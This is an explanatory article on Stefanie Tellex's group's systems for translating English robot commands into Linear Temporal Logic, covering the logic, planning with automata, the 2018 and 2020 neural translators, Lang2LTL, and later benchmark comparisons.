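# Translating Commands into Temporal Logic for Robots: The Work of Stefanie Tellex's Group

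## Why a robot's task might be written in temporal logic

Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must hold over time, for instance that a robot eventually reaches the store or that it never enters the kitchen. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Roboticists later used it to state tasks precisely enough for software to compute behaviour that fulfils them. Most people who might one day own a robot cannot write LTL formulas, so Stefanie Tellex, a computer scientist at Brown University, and her group, the Humans to Robots Laboratory, have built systems that translate English commands into LTL formulas, from which a planner works out what the robot should do.

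Brown CS News' *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Full Professor* (2025) reports that Tellex came to Brown in 2013 from MIT, where she had been technical lead of a project on spatial language for robots, and that Brown made her a full professor effective July 2025. Brown University's *Stefanie Tellex*, a profile from the time of her arrival, describes her aim as letting everyone talk to robots, at a time when operating one generally required fluency in programming languages. Brown Technology Innovations' *New Patents to Brown* (2021) announced a patent with the same purpose, on learning to map English commands to LTL.

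### Commands about the path

*Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) opens with the command "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen", given to a wheeled robot that might scuff the floor. Earlier systems had mostly translated commands into one of two forms, and neither suits this command well.

One way to specify a robot's task is as a goal state, a description of the world once the job is done. If the command is to reach the living room without entering the kitchen, the goal state "the robot is in the living room" is not enough, because it is also true of a robot that has just rolled through the kitchen. Another way is to list actions, such as forward, left, forward. A list can steer the robot around the kitchen, but only in one house and from one starting point, and it doesn't help once something goes wrong.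 In the lecture *Towards Complex Language in Partially Observed Environments*, Tellex (2020) described a robot that fails to pick up a cup. With only a list, the robot goes on to the next action anyway. If it has the goal of getting the cup onto the table, she said, "I have the ability to replan and find a new way".

To replan, a robot needs a model to plan in, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a numerical reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A planner uses these to compute a policy, which assigns an action to every state so as to earn the most reward on average. "Markov" means that the reward and what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

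A task is non-Markovian when its success depends on how the robot got there. An engineer could handle the kitchen command by attaching a penalty to the kitchen, but would have to choose its size, and if it is too small the planner will take the short cut. For another of Tellex's examples, "go through the yellow room to the blue room", no penalty or reward attached to a room is enough, because being in the blue room counts as success only if the robot has already been through the yellow room. Including the robot's whole past in the state would solve this but create far too many states. On a map of eight places, ten moves allow up to 8¹⁰ histories, which is more than a billion.

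Gopalan and colleagues chose LTL after comparing it with the two older options, action lists and goal states. Action lists need no planning and easily express an order, such as putting down the knife before moving, but they grow with the length of the trip and change with the building. Goal states are short, carry over to new buildings and have efficient planning algorithms, but they can't express that the knife must be put down first. An LTL formula is short, carries over and can often express the order as well. However, the time to compute a controller from it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case, although in practice it is usually much less.

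### The operators

An LTL formula starts from propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is at the bank". The formula as a whole is true or false of a trace, the record of which propositions are true at each step of a robot's run. Liu (2025), in *Robotic Language Grounding*, a doctoral thesis that Tellex supervised, sets out the operators. "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) work as in ordinary logic. The others are these:

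| Operator | Example | When the example is true |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ (not) | ¬kitchen | The robot is not in the kitchen at this step |
| X (next) | X hallway | The robot is in the hallway at the next step |
| F (eventually) | F store | The robot is at the store now or at some later step |
| G (always) | G door_closed | The door is closed now and at every later step |
| U (until) | ¬store U bank | The robot gets to the bank now or later, and is not at the store at any step before that |

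F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F ¬p, which means that p is never false.

The living-room command becomes F living_room ∧ G ¬kitchen. The order of G and ¬ matters, because ¬G kitchen would mean only that the robot is not always in the kitchen. The English leaves open whether the robot may enter the kitchen after it reaches the living room. G ¬kitchen bans the kitchen permanently. If the speaker cared only about the trip, ¬kitchen U living_room is the better formula, because it lifts the ban on arrival. The person or program writing the formula has to choose one reading, and the formula will be just as precise if that choice is wrong.

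### One command worked through

Take "go to the store, but only after the bank". In LTL this is

F store ∧ (¬store U bank)

The left half requires the robot to visit the store. The right half requires it to visit the bank and to stay out of the store until it has done so.

Suppose the robot's run is street, bank, street, store. It reaches the store at the fourth step, so F store is true. It reaches the bank at the second step without having been at the store, so ¬store U bank is also true, and the run passes. If the run is instead street, store, bank, store, F store is still true, but the robot is at the store at step two and does not reach the bank until step three. That makes ¬store U bank false, so the run fails. The robot visits the store again after the bank, but that does not change the result.

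Some speakers would accept that second run, because they want the robot to go to the store after the bank and don't mind if it also visits the store earlier. Their formula is F (bank ∧ F store), which means "eventually be at the bank, and from there eventually at the store". It is true of both runs.

To plan with the stricter formula, software first converts it into an automaton, a small state machine that keeps track of how much of the task is done or broken. Every LTL formula has such a machine, as Liu notes; the general kind, called a Büchi automaton, can handle traces that never end. For the store and the bank, four states are enough. The automaton changes state according to where the robot has just arrived:

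| Current state | Arrival at the bank | Arrival at the store | Arrival anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visited | Bank visited | Broken | Nothing visited |
| Bank visited | Bank visited | Done | Bank visited |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The first run takes the automaton from "nothing visited" to "bank visited" to "done". The second takes it to "broken" at step two, and it stays there.

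Next comes the map. Let it have eight places, among them the bank, the store and a square that lies between them. The planner pairs each place with each state of the automaton, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 combined states. If s is a place, q a state of the automaton, and δ(q, s′) the entry in the table for a robot that arrives at s′, then the probabilities of the combined model are

T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, s′), and 0 otherwise.

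The robot moves over the map as before, and the automaton updates its state as the robot moves. The planner gives a reward of 1 for entering any state marked "done" and 0 for entering any other. Three of the 32 combinations, such as being at the bank with nothing visited, are impossible, so at most 29 can occur.

The combined model is an ordinary MDP, so the planner needs no algorithm designed for history. On the map alone, a policy must assign one move to the square, and no single move is right. The combined model has separate states for "square, nothing visited" and "square, bank visited", so the planner sends the robot towards the bank from the first and towards the store from the second. Tellex said in her lecture that the planner keeps just enough of the past to evaluate the formula. For a command to pass through the green room, it keeps one extra bit, which records whether the robot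 has ever been there, and it does not record visits to the orange room.

Because the reward is discounted, the planner favors quick routes, and where moves sometimes go wrong it may accept a small risk of ending up "broken" for a shorter trip. A designer who wants the rule kept even if the trip becomes much longer has to set up the planning problem so that keeping the rule comes before speed.

Real commands combine several such conditions. In 2023, when her group presented Lang2LTL, a system that uses large language models for the translation, Tellex gave the example of a robot that should go down Thayer Street in Providence and meet her at the coffee shop, but avoid the CVS and stop at the bank first (Brown University, 2023). Without the street, the command becomes F coffee_shop ∧ (¬coffee_shop U bank) ∧ G ¬cvs, which is the store-and-bank formula with one prohibition added. Tellex said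 she wanted people to be able to give a robot "very rich, detailed, precise instructions".

The translation of English into temporal logic began before her group's work. Gopalan and colleagues credit Hadas Kress-Gazit and her co-workers, who from 2007 converted "structured English", a restricted set of sentence forms, into LTL for robots. In 2009, Juraj Dzifcak and colleagues used a hand-written grammar to translate a different fragment of English into a related logic.

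### Symbols and embeddings

Researchers disagree about whether a robot's task should be translated into a formula at all. In 2024 Vanya Cohen, Jason Xinyu Liu, Raymond Mooney, Tellex and David Watkins set out both sides in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, which is also a chapter of Liu's thesis. Grounding means connecting words to the things, places or formal symbols they stand for. The survey arranges systems along a line. Towards one end, systems translate commands into logic, a planning language, program code or a fixed menu of skills, all of which people have defined in advance. Towards the other, a neural network converts the command into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning it has learned from data, and uses them to produce positions for the robot's gripper or joints.

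A formal language narrows the range of outputs that a learning system has to search, so the system can learn from fewer examples. It also lets engineers leave mapping and motion planning to existing software. Given a formula and a model of the robot in its surroundings, existing tools can check whether the model satisfies the formula, build a controller that is correct by construction, or produce a counterexample that explains why the task cannot be done. These results apply to the model, so according to the survey they are only as reliable as the model is accurate.

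A drawback of formulas is that a command's meaning has to fit into the chosen formal language. LTL expresses order and prohibition concisely, but it lacks the quantifiers of first-order logic ("every", "some"), and the survey's example for "pick up the largest block" is written in Python. No known formal language captures all of English. In her 2020 lecture, Tellex peeled the tape off a pack of batteries and talked about starting from its corner, which had not been an object until she mentioned it. She was arguing that language and perception have to be closely tied, but the example also shows why it is hard to fix a vocabulary of propositions beforehand.

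Systems near the other end assume less, so with enough data they can learn meanings that nobody wrote down. The survey's examples include Google's RT family, which learned from a large collection of demonstrations and carried out spoken or written instructions on 22 kinds of robot. Such data is expensive to gather, and a network trained on one robot often needs more of it to work on another. According to the survey, there was also no clear route, as of 2024, from these networks to the interpretability and safety guarantees that formal methods offer.

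The survey supports this trade-off by comparing designs, without running the systems on a common test. Its claim about data rests partly on an older finding in machine learning that models with more built-in structure do better when examples are few, while less constrained ones can overtake them when examples are plentiful. The analogy is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of robots. The two camps also overlap. SayCan, which many would classify as a neural network system, picks from a fixed list of skills, and the survey criticises papers of this sort for seldom acknowledging how much their symbols contribute. It concedes that scale alone may win in the end if the supply of robot data keeps growing. Meanwhile, large language models have made translation into a formal language much easier, which the survey argues shifts research towards the questions of which language to use, where it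 comes from and how its symbols connect to the physical world.

An exact formula is of little use to a robot that lacks the skills to carry it out. Tellex has spoken bluntly about this weakness of symbols. She told the AI Institute, a robotics laboratory where she was then working full-time on foundation models for navigation and skill learning, that the list of things a robot can do "is very limited". She planned to expand it there from five or ten skills to a thousand.

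Using temporal logic on a robot also depends on perception. In *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, Tellex and Watkins (2026) recall that classical symbolic AI, whose showpiece was chess, assumed the program would be given the state of the board. They argue that a robot's success depends on actions that gather information. The four-state automaton, like the chess program, has to be given the current state. It moves to "bank visited" when the proposition "bank" becomes true, and on a real street some combination of map, sensors and software has to determine when that happens.

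## Learning to translate: the systems of 2018 and 2020

Structured English and hand-written grammars cover only the sentence forms that their designers foresaw. Gopalan and colleagues instead treated the problem as machine translation from English to LTL and trained a neural network on pairs of commands and formulas. Networks that translate English into French learn from vast collections of paired text, but nothing comparable existed for LTL, so the group also had to collect the pairs.

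### One symbol at a time

The network has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Both are recurrent, which means that they process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. The encoder reads the command word by word. At word t it computes new candidate values g for the hidden state and a set of weights z between 0 and 1, and mixes the old state with the new values:

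sₜ = (1 − zₜ) sₜ₋₁ + zₜ gₜ

The network keeps its previous value where a weight is near 0 and replaces it with one based on the new word where the weight is near 1. Training determines how the network computes z and g.

The encoder's state after the last word becomes the decoder's starting state. The decoder assigns a probability to every symbol that could come first in the formula, emits the most probable one, and takes that symbol as input for choosing the next. The probability of a whole formula y, made of symbols y₁ to y_M, given the command x is therefore a product:

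p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_M|x, y₁, …, y_M₋₁)

The command "Go through the yellow room to the blue room" should translate to F (Y ∧ F B), where Y means that the robot is in the yellow room and B that it is in the blue room. Putting each operator before its arguments makes brackets unnecessary and leaves five symbols: F, ∧, Y, F, B. If the decoder gives each correct symbol a probability of 0.99, the whole formula has a probability of 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For a formula of twenty symbols, the probability would be about 82%. The decoder never revises a symbol, so an early mistake stays in the formula.

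Gopalan and colleagues compared this plain network with two versions that add attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's output for every word, not only the final state. Standard attention weights the words using the words themselves. The group's variant uses only the decoder's state and the last symbol it emitted. They reasoned that people may phrase an unfamiliar command in unpredictable ways, whereas LTL has a small, fixed vocabulary.

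### Commands from the crowd

The commands came from two simulated settings. In the first, Cleanup World, a robot moves among coloured rooms and has to go through one room to reach another, or reach a room while avoiding another. In the second, a robot repeatedly scans a table and puts the blocks it finds into a bin, either all of them or only those of certain colours.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw pictures or short videos of a robot's behaviour and wrote a one-sentence instruction that would produce it. For tasks set in rooms, green arrows marked acceptable paths and red arrows marked unacceptable ones. The workers tended to write what the robot should do rather than what it should avoid. For example, when shown a robot that went to the green room and avoided the yellow one, many told it to go to the green room through whichever rooms the green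 arrows crossed. Those instructions fitted the picture but not the formula the researchers intended, so the researchers relabelled them by hand with formulas that matched them. They also discarded commands that showed a clear misunderstanding.

This left 501 room commands with 15 different formulas and 345 block commands with only 2. The researchers added 356 room commands from an earlier dataset and then enlarged both sets by swapping colours. For example, they made three more pairs from "Move to the red room" and its formula, F R, by substituting blue, green and yellow. The expanded sets had 3,382 room commands with 39 formulas and 745 block commands with 5.

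### What the accuracy figures measure

The group tested the networks by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the commands into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. A translation counted as correct only if the whole formula matched the reference.

| Network | Rooms, original | Rooms, expanded | Blocks, original | Blocks, expanded |
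|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 93.1% | 95.3% | 86.1% | 93.4% |
| Usual attention | 93.5% | 95.5% | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| Attention without the words | 93.2% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 93.9% |

These are good scores for recognising a new wording of a familiar formula. In the expanded room set, each formula has 87 commands on average, so the network has almost always seen the correct formula many times during training. On the original block commands, it had only two formulas to choose from and still got about one in seven wrong.

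Colour swapping makes the scores on the expanded data harder to interpret. Gopalan and colleagues describe ordinary cross-validation and do not mention keeping a command and its recoloured copies in the same part of the data. If they divided the commands at random, "move to the red room" would have had at least one of its three copies in the training data more than 99% of the time. Such copies may explain some of the improvement after expansion, which was about 2 percentage points for the rooms and 7 for the blocks, but not the 93% on the original room commands, which had no copies.

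A second experiment tested the network on formulas absent from its training data. The researchers trained it on all the commands for a random share of the 39 room formulas, then tested it on the commands for the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply. Their own form of attention did slightly better than the others on average, but they called this kind of generalisation an open problem.

Even the unseen formulas were not very new. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) counted the formula skeletons in the room data in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, which introduced Lang2LTL. A skeleton is what is left of a formula when its propositions are renamed in a fixed order, so F R and F B share one. The paper gives 6 skeletons in its main text and 4 in an appendix. On either count, the 39 formulas are mostly a few patterns filled in with different colours,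 so most of the held-out formulas would have had a familiar skeleton unless the training share was very small. The network often failed when only the combination of rooms was new. Liu and colleagues treat handling a new combination as a separate ability from handling a new skeleton. They credit the 2018 system with a limited form of the first ability and write that nobody before them had tested the second.

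Long commands, of up to 27 words, often produced invalid formulas, which any LTL parser would catch. Other errors were valid formulas with the rooms swapped, so the robot would avoid its destination and go to the room it was supposed to avoid. These errors tended to come from commands that contained small grammatical mistakes or lacked a keyword for one of the rooms.

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans*, Gopalan (2019) tried starting from word representations that another program had learned from large amounts of text. These helped with unseen formulas, especially when training data was scarce, but not in ordinary cross-validation, where the score on the expanded room set fell to 93.3%. Gopalan concluded that poor generalisation was a fundamental problem with such networks, because they do not learn to build the meaning of a sentence from the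 meanings of its parts.

### "Always" for a limited time

The 2018 system planned with geometric LTL, a variant of standard LTL in which each temporal operator applies only for a random number of steps. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) introduced this variant. Under geometric "always", the robot fails as soon as it breaks the rule. After each step on which the robot keeps the rule, the rule stays in force with probability μ; otherwise it expires and the robot has succeeded. Under geometric "eventually", the robot succeeds if it reaches the goal before the operator expires, and fails if it does not.

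Suppose μ is 0.99 and the rule is to stay out of the kitchen. The chance that the rule is still in force after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 300 steps it is about 5%.

Littman and colleagues wanted a way to state tasks that works in any environment, and they showed that ordinary rewards sometimes can't do this at all. In their example, a robot has two ways to reach a goal. The first always passes through one bad state. The second avoids it, but with probability p the robot slips into another bad state and is stuck there for good. To have the best chance of arriving without touching a bad state, the robot should always take the second way. Let the goal be worth 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and discount later rewards by 0.8 per step. The second way then has the higher value if

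0.8(1 − p) − 5pr > 0.8 − r

where the 5 is the discounted total of being stuck forever. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. With p = 0.3, no penalty works, because a larger r makes the risk of being stuck look worse faster than it makes the single bad step look worse. The formula ¬bad U goal gives the right choice for every p below 1.

Standard LTL has a different problem when the robot has to learn how its surroundings behave. For example, a robot might have to choose one of two charging pads and stay on it forever. It never slips off the first, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping off the second at each step. Over an endless run it will certainly slip off the second pad eventually, so under standard "always" it succeeds with probability 1 on the first pad and 0 on the second. The same is true for any nonzero chance of slipping, and no fixed number of trials can rule out a chance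 too small to have shown up yet. Under geometric "always" with μ = 0.99, the robot succeeds on the second pad about 99% of the time, so confusing the two pads barely affects its chance of success.

Later work made this precise. A task is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that one can bound without knowing the environment's probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2022 that LTL over infinite runs lacks this property. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), they proved that the 2017 objective has it. Their condition is that for any tolerance there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps get scores within that tolerance of each other. For a single geometric "always" with μ = 0.99 and a tolerance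 of 0.01, 459 steps are enough. For standard "always" no H is enough, because a robot can follow a rule for any number of steps and then break it.

These proofs concern robots that must learn their environment by trial and error, but the 2018 robot already had a model of its rooms or table. Gopalan and colleagues chose geometric LTL because ordinary MDP planners can handle it. They acknowledged that it gives up the guarantees and proofs of correctness that people usually choose LTL for.

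The drawback appeared in the block simulation. The robot consistently put every block in the bin when told to. When told to bin only the blocks that were not red, it began correctly and left the red ones on the table. With a discount factor of 0.99, it started to pick up red blocks after about 5 to 10 blocks had appeared. It also kept binning the other colours, even when red blocks were in the majority. Gopalan and colleagues attributed the failure to the limited period for which the formula holds. They wrote that raising the discount factor would make the robot obey for longer but would also lengthen planning.

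The proposition itself may have contributed to the problem. The paper describes it as a test of whether all blocks except the red ones are in the bin. If that means only that every other block must be in the bin, the formula allowed red blocks there too, so it did not prohibit what the robot did. Either way, the translation score would not have revealed the problem, because it compares only the formulas, without checking what the planner does with them.

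Gopalan and colleagues also ran the room commands on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, in a space with four coloured areas. Software turned speech into text, the neural network turned the text into a formula, and a planner computed the robot's moves in real time while a motion-capture system tracked its position. Most of the delay came from sending the speech over a computer network. They reported no success rate for this demonstration, which involved only short trips. A rule is much less likely to expire on a short trip than during endless sorting.

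### Learning from paths

Pairing commands with formulas requires someone who can write LTL. In *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020) trained a network on commands paired with paths on a map, without annotated formulas.

They took maps of ten US cities from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and had software generate paths between landmarks. The software deliberately did not always choose the shortest path, since a network could otherwise do well by learning to go straight to the destination and ignoring the rest of the command. Crowd workers saw two paths on a map and wrote an instruction that described one and ruled out the other. This produced 18,060 examples. Training on each example then went as follows:

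1. An encoder reads the command and a decoder proposes formulas symbol by symbol. A grammar check allows only symbols that can lead to a valid formula, which removes the invalid outputs that the 2018 network sometimes produced.
2. A search keeps the 20 most probable formulas.
3. Software takes each formula along the recorded path and, at every place, rewrites it to what remains to be done. Logicians call this progression. F (bank ∧ F store) becomes F store when the path reaches the bank, and simply "true" when it reaches the store. A permanent prohibition never shrinks in this way, so the software checks it separately at every step.
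4. A formula earns a reward of 1 if the path satisfies it and 0 if not.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that the rewarded formulas become more probable for that command.

The fourth step is the weak point, because one path satisfies many formulas. For the command "go to the store, but only after the bank", the path street, bank, street, store satisfies the correct formula, F store ∧ (¬store U bank), but also F (bank ∧ F store), F store, F bank and G ¬kitchen. All five earn the same reward. More examples do not necessarily help, because every path that satisfies the correct formula also reaches the store, so a network that outputs F store for all such commands will be rewarded every time.

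The second path the workers saw could have supplied the missing evidence. It had the same start and destination as the first, so F store is true of both, and penalizing formulas that fit the rejected path would have penalized F store. But the reward Patel and colleagues describe uses only the path that the worker's instruction was about.

They reported that the system interpreted commands correctly 76.9% of the time on average. For each city, they reported how often the planned path ended in the right place. This ranged from 68.8% of test commands in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to 89.9% in Philadelphia, and averaged about 80%. A simpler network that predicted only the destination averaged about 69%. It could go wrong on commands like "go to A after going to B", which name the final destination first.

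A robot following the formula F store can end in the right place but skip the bank, so comparing whole paths is more informative. Patel and colleagues counted how many edits would turn the planned path into the recorded one. Their system's paths needed 1.1 to 3.1 edits on average, depending on the city, compared with 2.2 to 4.3 for the simpler network. This suggests that the system had learned more than destinations, although the measure is also imperfect because two different paths can both obey a command.

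On SAIL, an older set of 3,266 commands and paths in artificial hallways, the system reached the right place for 66.9% of single sentences, below the 71.1% of an earlier network that translated commands directly into actions. Using formulas helped most with commands that depend on order. On the roughly one-fifth of sentences that contain words such as "until" or "finally", the system's paths were 1.27 edits away from the recorded ones, compared with 3.91 for a network without LTL.

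Patel and colleagues trained a separate model for each city, and each model could produce formulas only about the landmarks on its own map. A model trained on Providence had no symbol for a concert hall in Austin, even if it could translate the same command about a landmark in Providence. Moving the robot to a new city meant generating new paths, paying people to describe them and training again.

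## Lang2LTL: separating the places from the structure of the command

"Go to the store, but only after the bank" has the same structure as "go to the concert hall, but only after the library". In Lang2LTL, Liu and colleagues handled names and structure separately, so that only the names change in a new city.

### Three modules

Suppose the command is "go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank". GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, first picks out the referring expressions, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank". Its prompt contains a task description and examples, and it gets no further training. It has to copy each phrase whole because "the store on Main Street" describes one place, though ordinary software for finding names might mark "store" and "Main Street" as two.

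The second module matches each expression to an entry in a database of landmarks. An entry contains an identifier, a description taken from the map (such as the street, the type of shop and the opening hours) and a function that tests whether the robot is there. A language model turns the expression and every description into embeddings. The module then chooses the landmark whose embedding points in the direction most similar to that of the expression:

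k* = argmaxₖ [g(r) · g(zₖ)] / [‖g(r)‖ ‖g(zₖ)‖]

Here r is the expression, zₖ is the description of landmark k, and g turns text into an embedding. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings are long, but in a two-dimensional example with the expression at (3, 4), a shop at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a bank at (4, −3) scores 0, so the module picks the shop. In the paper's example, "the store on Main Street" becomes `walmart` and "the bank" becomes `chase`.

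Software now replaces the expressions with placeholders, which gives "go to A, but only after B". The third module translates this sentence into the lifted formula F A ∧ (¬A U B). It uses T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose. Finally, software puts the identifiers back:

F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase)

This is the earlier store-and-bank formula with the names of two real businesses.

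The translator handles only five placeholders and up to ten operators. Nothing in its input or output depends on the city, so it needs no retraining for a new one. The robot still needs a map with labelled landmarks and a way to track its own position. Lifting also makes training data easier to find, since commands about rooms, streets and offices can all train the same translator once placeholders replace the names.

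Both parts of this design have precursors at Brown. In 2020 Matthew Berg, Tellex and colleagues used a network to generate the structure of a formula and then filled in the landmarks. Lang2LTL takes its cosine matching from that work. In 2022 Eric Hsiung, Tellex and colleagues mapped commands to lifted LTL so that a translator could be reused in new domains.

The matching formula always returns some landmark, even when the place in the command is missing from the map. A robot told to go to the aquarium in a city without one would head for whichever landmark scores highest. If the map has two Starbucks with the same description, Lang2LTL picks one at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the user in such cases. The system also ignores pronouns, so it cannot tell what "it" refers to in "go to the bank, then never return to it".

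### Ruling out malformed formulas

A language model such as T5 generates each token of its output from a vocabulary of about 32,000, very few of which belong in an LTL formula. Liu and colleagues therefore used constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would make the formula invalid, as the grammar check of Patel and colleagues does.

As in the 2018 system, operators come before their arguments, so the lifted formula is ∧ F A U ¬ A B. Software can check the grammar by counting the positions that still need a symbol, starting from one. The operators ∧ and U each fill a position and open two more, F and ¬ each fill one and open one, and a placeholder fills one without opening any. After each of the seven symbols, the count is 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0. The model must stop exactly when the count reaches 0. Beyond a set depth, the software allows only placeholders, which forces the formula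 to end.

These rules guarantee a valid formula, but it can still be the wrong one. For example, F B ∧ (¬B U A) passes every check and sends the robot to the store before the bank. Constrained decoding improved T5 only slightly on familiar formulas and much more on unfamiliar ones, where the unconstrained model more often broke the grammar. The fine-tuned models' most common remaining error was a valid formula that fitted none of the patterns in the data.

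### The data and the holdout tests

Liu and colleagues adapted 15 task patterns from a published catalogue of robot missions. Six appear here with shortened commands from the data. The arrow → means "if … then".

| Pattern | Command | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Go to the Thai restaurant (a) and the Vietnamese one (b) | F a ∧ F b |
| Sequence visit | Visit the sandwich shop (a), followed by the café (b) | F (a ∧ F b) |
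| Ordered visit | Find the gift shop (b), but not until you find the exchange bureau (a) | F b ∧ (¬b U a) |
| Patrolling | Keep visiting the post office (a) and the shoe repair shop (b) | G F a ∧ G F b |
| Delayed reaction | Once you visit the bank (a), you must visit the restaurant (b) | G (a → F b) |
| Global avoidance | Never reach the bank (a) or the park (b) | G ¬a ∧ G ¬b |

The second and third patterns are the lenient and strict readings of the store-and-bank command. The translator has to use phrases such as "followed by" and "not until" to tell them apart.

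The researchers varied the number of places in each pattern from one to five, where the pattern allowed it, which gave 47 lifted formulas. They collected 1,156 English commands for these formulas and swapped the placeholders, so that "go to A after B" also appears as "go to B after A". This produced 49,655 commands with 2,125 different formulas. The longest formula has 67 symbols and the average is 19, compared with an average of about 5 in the 2018 room data.

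Besides the usual cross-validation on new wordings, Liu and colleagues ran two harder tests. In the first, the test formulas followed known patterns but had new skeletons. For example, a translator might be trained on ordered visits to two and four places, then tested on visits to three. In the second, they removed whole patterns from training, so a translator might be tested on patrolling without having been trained on it.

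Liu and colleagues compared six translators: T5 with and without constrained decoding, a fine-tuned GPT-3, GPT-3 and GPT-4 working from prompts, and a smaller network trained from scratch. The fine-tuned language models did best on new wordings but lost the most accuracy on the harder tests. Every translator did worst on new patterns. Only the prompted GPT models got a meaningful share of those right, mostly short formulas or ones that shared parts with familiar patterns. They concluded that unseen formulas remained an open problem. For the full system, they chose T5 with constrained decoding because it was cheap to run and could not produce syntax errors.

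### Where the errors arise

The main test used 2,100 commands, 100 for each of 21 cities that the system had not seen before. The first module recognised referring expressions with 98.0% accuracy, and the second matched them to landmarks with 98.2% accuracy. The whole system produced the correct formula, including the names, for 81.83% of commands.

By a rough calculation, translation is the largest source of errors in this test. If the first two modules err independently, together they get about 96% of commands right, so the translator must be right about 85% of the time. The 98.2% may be a score per expression rather than per command, and the lifted commands contain almost four expressions on average. In that case, the first two modules together get about 91% of commands right and the translator about 89%.

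The test was easy for the matching module, however, because GPT-4 had written the referring expressions from the same map entries that the module searches. For a café in Seattle whose entry lists Chinese food and an address on South King Street, the phrase was "Chinese cafe on South King Street". Residents might use a nickname or mention a green awning, and the database would contain neither. The sentences around the names came from the lifted data, so the test reused the same 47 formulas in new cities.

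A retrained version of Berg's network did clearly worse on these commands, and so did GPT-4 when it had to produce the whole formula in one step. GPT-4's prompt included an example of every formula skeleton but no list of landmarks, so it had to guess the identifiers. Liu and colleagues had tried including the list, but accuracy went down.

Lang2LTL did much worse on commands that crowd workers had written for earlier projects. It scored 49.4% on Berg's street-map commands, only slightly above the 45.9% of Berg's own network, and both scores had a spread of more than 12 points. A single score for the whole system cannot show whether the wording, the formulas or the names caused the errors.

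The results on the 2018 room commands are easier to interpret. Lang2LTL scored 78.3% without training on that data, while Berg's network scored 2.6%. A network of the 2018 type, which had trained on room commands, scored 95.5%. Names like "the red room" should be easy to match, so most of Lang2LTL's errors probably come from translation. Liu and colleagues note that some of the formula skeletons in the room data were missing from their own data.

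Spatial phrases also caused problems. In a trial with ten commands containing them, the first module found the right expressions in five. Given a command to pass to the right of a Dairy Queen and end at the entrance of a Wells Fargo, it returned the business names but dropped "right of" and "entrance of". Lang2LTL-2 (2024), which Liu also describes in his thesis, added a module for phrases such as "the red car to the right of the bakery". This module compares directions between objects on the map, and the system can use images as well as text to identify these objects. The system's reported accuracy was 93.53% on 21,780 commands in unseen environments.

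### Matching names since 2023

Later tests by other groups used names that were harder to match to the database. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores each stage of translation separately. It has three simulated settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. Each command comes with its lifted and full formulas, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The warehouse commands avoid the database's words, so a bench may be called a "long chair" and a wine glass a "glass for alcoholic beverage".

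NL2TL, a system from another group that also uses placeholders, translated 100% of the lifted commands correctly in all three settings. The benchmark has only 43 formula templates, so this is weak evidence of how well NL2TL handles new formulas. Matching was much harder. In the warehouse, the best GPT model that English and colleagues tried got every name right in only 13.0% of commands, even with the full list of objects in its prompt.

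They then combined the best available component for each stage. The strongest combination scored 60.1% for traffic lights, 54.4% for search and rescue and 46.2% for the warehouse. These figures are probably too high. A formula with a wrong name is wrong, so the warehouse score should not exceed 13.0%. The 46.2% equals the share of formulas that gave the right answer on both sample traces, and eight of the paper's nine end-to-end scores match the trace results in this way. The trace test is weaker because a formula with a wrong name can still pass it. For example, a formula that wrongly forbids the chair as well as the bench still gives the right answer on any trace that touches neither, and on any trace that touches the bench.

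English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, ran Lang2LTL on the same benchmark and compared it with GinSign, their own system:

| Setting | Lang2LTL, structure only | Lang2LTL, names included | GinSign, names included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 95.0% |

All of Lang2LTL's errors here come from the names, whereas most seemed to come from translation in its original test. Cosine matching works well when a phrase repeats words from the database, but much less well otherwise.

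GinSign replaces cosine matching with a trained classifier that works in two steps. For "drop off the long chair at the loading dock", it first chooses an action, `deliver`. This action is defined as taking an item and a location, so the classifier then chooses one of each from separate lists. With 80 items and 10 locations, it chooses from two short lists instead of 800 combinations. The lists are part of the classifier's input, so an engineer can replace them without changing the network.

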